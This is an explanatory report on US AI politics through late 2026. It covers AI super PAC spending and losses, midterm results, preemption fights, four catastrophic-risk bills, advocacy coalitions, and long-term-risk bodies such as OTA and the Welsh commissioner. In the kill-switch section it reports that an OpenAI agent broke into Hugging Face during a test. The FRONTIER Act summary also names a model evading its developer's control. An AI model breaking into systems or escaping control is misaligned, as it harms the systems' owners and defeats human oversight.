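The AI-backed super PAC mostly lost when it took larger risks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest general election bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint, whom the super PAC also backed, lost in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called reliably Republican. A seat that looks safe during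 the primary may therefore not be safe in November.

Giving money to likely winners can still make sense. In a safe seat, money can matter in the primary, which usually decides who goes to Congress. Donors may also hope that a grateful legislator will take their calls. But politicians do not always adopt the positions of those who fund them. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

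### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

| Count | What it covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | Reported spending for or against congressional candidates | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Transformer, December 2026 | Reported spending for or against candidates | Not included here | $26.4 million |
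| Bloomberg | Spending on the midterms more broadly | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

Super PACs must report what they spend to support or oppose particular federal candidates. Transformer's figure combines Jobs and Democracy's $18.5 million with the $7.9 million given in its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). It is higher than Citation Needed's figure, probably because it is more recent. Bloomberg's totals are larger, presumably because they include state elections, general advertising about AI and money passed to other groups. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a state senator running for Congress in California. The smaller figures are easier for outsiders to check because Public First supplied its own total.

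Two other totals are broader. Stan gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs in congressional races, including groups outside both networks, such as Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that supports more regulation. The $250 million total in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, also includes the crypto industry, which accounts for about $170 million.

Announced fundraising totals can also mislead. Leading the Future said it had more than $140 million in commitments, but Citation Needed found only about $81 million in its committees' filings. Brockman's cancelled $25 million would explain part of the gap, and money held by the non-profit may explain more. Neither network was among the year's largest spenders. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election.

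### What the results say about AI

Carson called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several Democrats agreed they had a mandate to regulate AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Those who see a mandate can point to Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both helped write state AI laws and won seats in Congress, and to exit polls in which most voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

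A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which side of the AI industry had backed them. The results fit better with a national Democratic wave in which AI was incidental. If voters had been choosing candidates by their views on AI, Republicans who favoured regulation should have done better than those who opposed it, but most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network supported them. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary, kept his seat.

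In South Carolina, Andrews attacked Graham over data centres and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In Mississippi, Colom campaigned on the cost of living and health care and won a state that Trump had carried by nearly 23. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) links his victory to an unpopular war in Iran and high prices. Democrats could evidently win very Republican states without making AI their main subject. AI may still have added to the Democratic wave, because Trump prominently supported data centres and voters might have held that against his whole party. A better test of AI's effect would compare candidates of the same party who ran in similar districts but disagreed about AI.

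The evidence is strongest for opposition to data centres. Stan counted 41 local ballot measures, and voters restricted or rejected data centres in 40 of them. Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The two counts may define a measure differently, but the result was lopsided either way. Unlike votes for Congress, these votes were about data centres alone. But they took place where opponents were organised enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the country as a whole may be less hostile.

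Most opponents of data centres, however, vote against them for reasons other than catastrophic AI risk. Even Rutinel's victory is weak evidence of voters' views on loss of control, because Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Wiener has written laws on catastrophic risk, but he won in San Francisco, where a Democrat with almost any view on AI would have beaten a Republican. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won easily, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, but as part of an attack on technology billionaires who build themselves bunkers. This made the danger sound like another grievance against the rich.

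Politicians may act on a mandate even if the evidence for it is weak. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. But Leading the Future can achieve much of what it wants by blocking new federal safeguards, which is easier than passing a law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 55 seats in January, with Alaska still undecided as of mid-November, so they would need four or five Republican votes.

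## Cross-party bills and coalitions on AI

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. They would then need four Republican votes to pass most AI laws, which seems attainable because several Republicans already sponsor AI bills with Democrats. However, by early December 2026 neither chamber had voted on any of the main bills about catastrophic AI risk.

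AI divides both parties internally. Democrats generally favour stricter rules than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map", even within their own parties. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, thought the new dividing line ran between people who trust government to write good rules for AI and people who fear that rules will stifle innovation and protect large companies. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, had disagreed about app stores but introduced an AI accountability bill together. Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both argued against creating a new AI agency. These alliances make AI look like a cross-cutting issue, which party leaders often avoid.

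### Bills on children and deepfakes

Members of Congress agree most easily on harms that people have already suffered. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, and Trump signed it. The law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed without objection the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

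The GUARD Act, introduced by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* lists 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, and rates it the most likely of the current AI bills to become law. Hawley's bill on catastrophic risk has only two cosponsors. His reputation can't explain the difference, since he leads both bills, but it might matter that the risk bill would give the government much more power over companies.

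Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, leads another child-safety bill with the Democrat Brian Schatz. The bill would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Cruz was also the main author of the attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

### The fight over preemption

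Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. He put this moratorium in Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Provisions of such a bill have to concern taxes or spending, so under Cruz's proposal, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). On 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1.

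The near-unanimous vote overstates support for state regulation, since Cruz himself was among the 99. He and Blackburn had negotiated a compromise, which collapsed shortly before the vote. In September he said his idea for a moratorium was "not at all dead". Senators who did oppose the moratorium had different reasons. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and about Tennessee's musicians, whose voices a state law protects from AI imitation. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate catastrophic risk.

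Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn by adding it to the annual defence bill, but failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Even so, Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

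In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use the models. In return, the largest developers would have had to accept outside audits. Two more House Democrats supported the draft, but the co-chairs of the party's AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed the limits on state regulation, as did Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

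The dispute has since narrowed to whether federal rules should be a ceiling or a floor. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them three, a federal ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in force and override only weaker state rules. When Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a bill in July, the bill still set a ceiling on state rules for transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that set a floor instead.

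Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor takes away much of what the industry hoped to get in exchange for accepting audits. The industry trade group CCIA wants a single national rulebook and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly AI would spread.

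### Four bills on catastrophic risk

Four bills deal directly with catastrophic AI risk.

| Bill | Sponsors | Enforced by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Two Republicans, one Democrat | Department of Energy | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Department of Commerce | In House committees, with a rewrite under way |
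| AI Kill Switch Act | One Republican and one Democrat lead it | Department of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | One independent and one Democrat lead it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No vote |

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about their most advanced models before releasing them, so that the department could judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" were. The magazine *Reason*, which opposes the bill, says the department could then nationalise the technology, but this is the most alarming reading of the bill. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* counts only one cosponsor among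 the 28 members of the committee that would have to approve it.

The FRONTIER Act is the more detailed bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of incident:

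- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing these risks and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The secretary of commerce could restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

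The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to eliminate catastrophic risk. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, considering the probability and size of both. One simple way to apply this test is

p(benefit) × B > p(catastrophe) × C

where B is the value of the benefit and C is the cost of the catastrophe. A model with a 90 per cent chance of producing $100 billion in benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because $90 billion is more than $10 billion. The test gives little guidance on human extinction, since nobody agrees on a value for C. The original bill also let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would escape the law.

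The AI Kill Switch Act deals more narrowly with loss of control. Lieu introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

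Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force companies to dissolve. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks (MeriTalk's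 *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Some existing models arguably come close to this, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted the definition.

Republican senators have also disagreed with each other about catastrophic risk. On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to speed up his bill requiring an AI kill switch, using a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

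Thune, now the Senate majority leader, was meanwhile negotiating a broader bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. They discussed requiring developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting government auditors test their products. The bill would also have blocked state laws on some of the same risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) considered it the AI bill most likely to advance that year, but the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go.

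### What the Democratic Congress can pass

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a final vote. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. To reach those numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators. They will have at least 259 House seats, so they would also need up to 31 Republican representatives.

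Those votes still seem likely to be needed, given Trump's position on AI. After the election he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk. In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as having auditors assess safety. Republicans in Congress might still vote for a bill he disliked, but few would want to override him on an issue that hardly any voters rank first.

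Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want official safety standards, while others want to require AI companies to get a federal charter, as banks do. Capitol Releases quotes safety groups that welcomed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as an improvement on the June draft but still wanted changes. The parties also haven't agreed on preemption, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

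One way to avoid a veto is to attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of preemption tried this in 2025 and failed, but it would let Democrats bargain with the White House. A tax on data centres could pass in a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate. Safety tests would be harder to include because they are not mainly about money. Trump could also veto a budget bill.

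Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents from companies without the president's agreement. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. National Law Review expects this kind of oversight to come first, and gives bills on children's online safety and chip export controls the best chance of becoming law.

### Coalitions outside the parties

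Organisations that seldom agree on other issues have also joined campaigns about AI. More than 40 have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March 2026 statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as groups that campaign against superintelligence, such as ControlAI and Pause AI.

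These organisations can reach churchgoers and union members who would ignore an AI researcher. But their aims may be quite different from keeping humans in charge. An actors' union, for example, has an interest in stopping studios from replacing its members with digital copies, and even a perfectly controllable AI system could produce those copies. The breadth of the coalition is therefore better evidence of general unease about AI than of support for any particular limit on the most powerful models.

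In Britain, ControlAI asks members of both houses of parliament to support a more specific demand, binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 members, roughly 7 per cent of the two houses, had backed it, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer. ControlAI's statement asked the Labour government to keep its promise to regulate, but the King's Speech five months later contained no AI bill.

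In the first week of December 2026, an American group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. It is modelled on the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons production. In 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one. The Democrats then adopted the idea and lost the 1984 presidential election heavily. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the freeze, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles.

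Supporters of a nuclear freeze can reasonably claim that they made arms control more attractive to Reagan, though a new Soviet leader also made it much easier. Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, hopes Republicans will change their minds as abruptly as Reagan did. He thinks even people who favour unrestricted AI now recognise that their position is untenable, but Trump's statements since the election suggest otherwise.

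### What it costs to sponsor a bill

A member of Congress can sponsor dozens of bills without spending time on any of them. She takes a position that a rival can use against her, but sponsorship doesn't show that she would give up anything else for the bill. Signing a declaration is even easier, particularly if it asks for something nearly everyone supports.

Time on the House or Senate floor is scarce, so how leaders use it is better evidence of their priorities. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills to suit the committees that would handle them. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. The House then left until after the election.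 After Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, Thune could still have scheduled a normal debate and vote. That would have taken several days, and Thune was still trying to reach agreement on his own bill.

Some members want a special committee on AI, which would give the subject the dedicated arena that Schattschneider thought a conflict needed. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against it because it would take work away from them. These Democrats may well support strict AI laws, but they don't want to give up control of the subject to get them.

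Some of the bills' supporters will soon have more power to set priorities. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November, and Casar already chairs the party's progressive caucus. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the agenda on the first day of the new Congress, and Casar publicly agreed. If Democratic leaders gave up another bill to make room for a vote on such a pause, that would be much stronger evidence that they prioritize it than more sponsors would be.

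### Bipartisan or partisan strategy

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether to keep the support of both parties or accept help from whichever party is more willing. Some fear that if one party adopts AI safety, opposing it will become part of the other party's identity. They cite gun control, which became much more partisan after activists took over the National Rifle Association in 1977 and shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to own guns. Their model is the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the Senate approved 83 to 0. They would avoid language that sounds left-wing or right-wing and keep some distance from campaigners on issues such as biased algorithms.

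Others reply that a proposal with mild support in both parties is easy to ignore. A party that adopts a cause brings money, staff and activists, and it can do useful work even in opposition. Parties have also passed major laws alone. Democrats passed Barack Obama's health care law in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and it survived when Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017.

The Affordable Care Act survived attempts to repeal it partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance. A later Republican majority undid much of the Democrats' 2022 climate law. A law that prevented an AI catastrophe would be more like the climate law, because the people it saved would never know who they were. That is a good reason to want votes from both parties. However, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, had advantages that AI safety lacks. Scientists could measure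 the ozone hole, and the main American manufacturer of the chemicals responsible came to support an international limit.

There is less evidence on AI that Republicans oppose safety rules because Democrats have adopted them. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Utah is heavily Republican, and a House committee passed the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill did not pass the Senate.

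The White House called Fiefia's AI bill "unfixable" seven months before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, even though Fiefia is a Republican. Keeping AI safety separate from the Democrats evidently did not protect it from a Republican White House. Republican voters seem not to have minded the bill. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The primary was about other things too, so the result doesn't show that the bill helped him.

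Sanders's proposal does not seem to have driven Republicans away immediately. Kennedy and Thune were working on their bills after Sanders and Casar announced theirs, and Sanders spoke about AI at a conference that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also attended. A few weeks is too short a time to judge the proposal's effect, though, since the American parties took decades to separate on the environment. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have already begun to move apart on AI.

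The complaint that bipartisan proposals get ignored is partly true. Three of the four catastrophic risk bills had sponsors from both parties, and none of the three reached a vote. One-party control has produced more law in the states. California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office, all have laws on frontier model safety.

Those state laws might not have lasted without help from Republicans in Congress. Democrats were a minority in both chambers in 2025, and Blackburn's amendment removed a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws. So far, cross-party coalitions have been better at blocking federal preemption than at passing safety rules, perhaps because people who disagree about which rules to adopt can still agree to oppose preemption.

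The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will force Democrats to choose between the two strategies. If they keep Obernolte's support by restoring the limit on state rules, they may get a federal law that weakens the protections their states have passed. If they lose his support by insisting on a federal minimum that states can exceed, they can probably still pass the bill in the House, but it would have less chance in the Senate and would be easier for Trump to veto. They could then campaign on the bill in 2028 and try again in 2029 if they won the presidency. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would find that a long wait, though it is normal for most laws.

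## Public bodies that represent long-term and technological risks outside parties

A permanent public body does not have to win elections, so it can work on a risk that parties neglect. The table compares five bodies that legislatures created to consider new technologies or the distant future.

| Body | Strongest power | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents | Up to 143 staff; $21.3 million in 1995 | Congress stopped funding it in 1995 |
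| Finland's Committee for the Future | Prepares parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | 17 members of parliament | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Right to enough time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Its own line in parliament's budget | Closed in 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Could seek the suspension of official permits | About 35 staff | Became a deputy to another ombudsman in 2012 |
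| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Formal reviews of public bodies | About £1.6 million a year | Still in office |

### Advising a legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members felt outmatched by the president's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, committee chairs could ask OTA for a study, and a board of six Democrats and six Republicans supervised it. Its reports could draw attention to a risk and set out options for responding, but they did not recommend one.

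Supporters credit OTA with changing some decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* says OTA's study of the Social Security Administration's computers led to savings of $368 million. OTA also doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, would work, but Congress kept funding the research, and conservatives cited the episode as proof that OTA was biased.

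After winning control of Congress in 1994, Republicans wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, would provide 11 per cent of the cut. Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports, which could take 18 months or more, often came too late. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the main motive for closing it was to give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere.

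Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that created it, so the office has legal powers it can't use without money. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Congress has instead expanded technology assessment at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

Finland's Committee for the Future consists of politicians from the parties in parliament. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technologies, and in 2021 it put questions to the language model GPT-3. Because it normally handles reports rather than bills, it is hard to name a law it changed. Its clearest effect is to make ministers regularly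 discuss the long term with members of parliament.

### Delaying bills and challenging permits

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, gave its commissioner for future generations more power. The 2001 law, which the commission reproduced in translation, let him see every bill and attend committee debates. He could demand information from government bodies, though a minister could withhold it on grounds such as security. Committee chairs also had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion on a bill he thought particularly important to future generations.

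According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the commission's most important power was its right to time, which let it delay bills. A government that needs a bill passed by a certain date has good reason to bargain with someone who can delay it. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council, which promotes such bodies, argues that the commission had an informal veto. But the only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, seldom delayed bills, and did so behind the scenes, because it risked antagonising everyone. He also sat on the steering committee for a compulsory pension law, although that does not show that he changed the law.

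The commission closed when Shoham's term ended in 2006. Members of the Knesset had objected to its cost and to its interference in their work. A 2010 amendment formally abolished it, according to *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), a Knesset bill to revive the commission. The bill would have restored the commissioner's access to information and committees, but it did not entitle the commissioner to time to prepare an opinion.

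Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, ask authorities to suspend permits and take part in court cases. He objected to a straw-burning power plant planned for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. The plant was never built, but local winemakers had also opposed it. In 2012 a new law merged Hungary's specialised ombudsmen into one office, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy with much less freedom to act alone.

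### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 such bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh government. Ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years to advise these bodies and monitor their progress. The commissioner can also formally review a body under section 20 of the Act, and that body must take part and respond.

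Derek Walker, the current commissioner, calls the section 20 review power his strongest but "not a strong power". Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow his recommendations, according to Minnis, but Walker told a committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, that they are not required to deliver on them. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that commissioners had used section 20 only twice in ten years. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) covers a third review, of Project Ynni.

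These reviews are expensive, and commissioners have depended on ministers to pay for them. An accounting rule also stops Walker from saving unspent funds for a review, a restriction the committee called unacceptable. His office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

The best-known decision associated with the Act is the Welsh government's decision in 2019 to cancel a motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed the motorway, but the first minister gave its cost and environmental harm as his reasons, so he might have cancelled it anyway. Campaigners unsuccessfully used the Act to challenge planning decisions about fast-food outlets, but a seaweed farm cited it in a successful appeal against a short-term licence.

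Walker has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. This position concerns data centres rather than catastrophic AI risk.

### Whether party support protected them

All six sponsors of the 2001 bill to create Israel's commission belonged to Shinui, a secular liberal party, and they were its entire parliamentary group. Shinui grew to 15 seats in 2003 but lost all of them in March 2006, the year Shoham's term ended. The commission therefore lost the party with the most reason to defend it, though it might have annoyed legislators enough for them to close it anyway.

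Support from several parties didn't necessarily protect these bodies. Electing Hungary's ombudsman for future generations took a two-thirds majority, so Fidesz, then the main opposition party, must have supplied votes. Fidesz won its own two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to weaken the office. It was reorganising all the specialised ombudsmen at the time, so the change doesn't show particular hostility to future generations. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a bipartisan board and a Republican champion, Amo Houghton, who tried to save part of it by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. He couldn't persuade enough of his party, which had long been suspicious of OTA's work.

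Finland's committee may be safer from abolition because every large party has seats on it. A party that abolished it would take positions away from its own members, whereas legislators lose nothing by abolishing an outside commissioner. The committee also has little power to obstruct legislators.

The Welsh commissioner's office spent its first ten years under Labour, the party that created it. Labour lost power in May 2026, and the nationalist party Plaid Cymru now leads the government. That month, in the article *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the new government to choose long-term action over short-term fixes. The office has survived its first change of governing party, but that change was only a few months ago.

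Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor McKillop, who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, cite Israel as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. But weak bodies can be closed too. OTA couldn't delay bills, and Congress still closed it. The three bodies that lost their funding, closed or lost their independence all did so after an election changed who held power. That change seems to matter at least as much as a body's legal powers, though five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

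### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Walker expects about 360,000 people to be born in Wales over the next 20 years, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. Decisions made today will affect them, but they have no vote. Current voters often give politicians little reward for preventing harm. A commissioner with a seven-year term can argue for policies whose benefits will arrive after the next election.

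This is a good argument for having someone speak about slow problems such as pollution, but it applies less well to catastrophic AI risk. If the danger is greatest in the next ten years, most of the people at risk are alive now and many can vote. They lack representation because few of them base their vote on AI, not because they are unborn. Human extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, but philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone.

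A commissioner for future generations also cannot ask them what they want, and they cannot vote the commissioner out for misjudging their interests. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a message from an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks Wales for its bold decisions. Some real ten-year-olds in 2050 might be grateful for fewer data centres, but others might have preferred the jobs or medical research that AI could have brought.

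One member of the Knesset made a similar complaint about Israel's commission, saying it had not properly distinguished between giving legislators facts and deciding for them what was morally right. This objection has some force against a commissioner who can delay a bill, but much less against one who only gives advice, because elected politicians can reject the advice.

But advice that politicians can reject may become a substitute for action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned the Senedd committee of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies use the Act's language while continuing to undermine it. Climate Cymru, a campaign group, complained of "tick-box exercises". The Auditor General for Wales found that the Act had influenced planning and everyday decisions but was not producing the intended system-wide change.

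Giving a commissioner more power would make the office harder to ignore but also strengthen the complaint that an unelected official is overruling elected ones. The Senedd committee, whose members came from four parties, proposed letting the commissioner take public bodies to court when their decisions conflict with the Act's goals. A judge would decide whether those bodies had followed a law that elected politicians had passed, which is easier to justify than giving the commissioner a veto. The committee also wanted the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund the commissioner.

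### Government AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than the Welsh commissioner but less independence. It is part of a government department, and ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, so AISI's is about $80 million.

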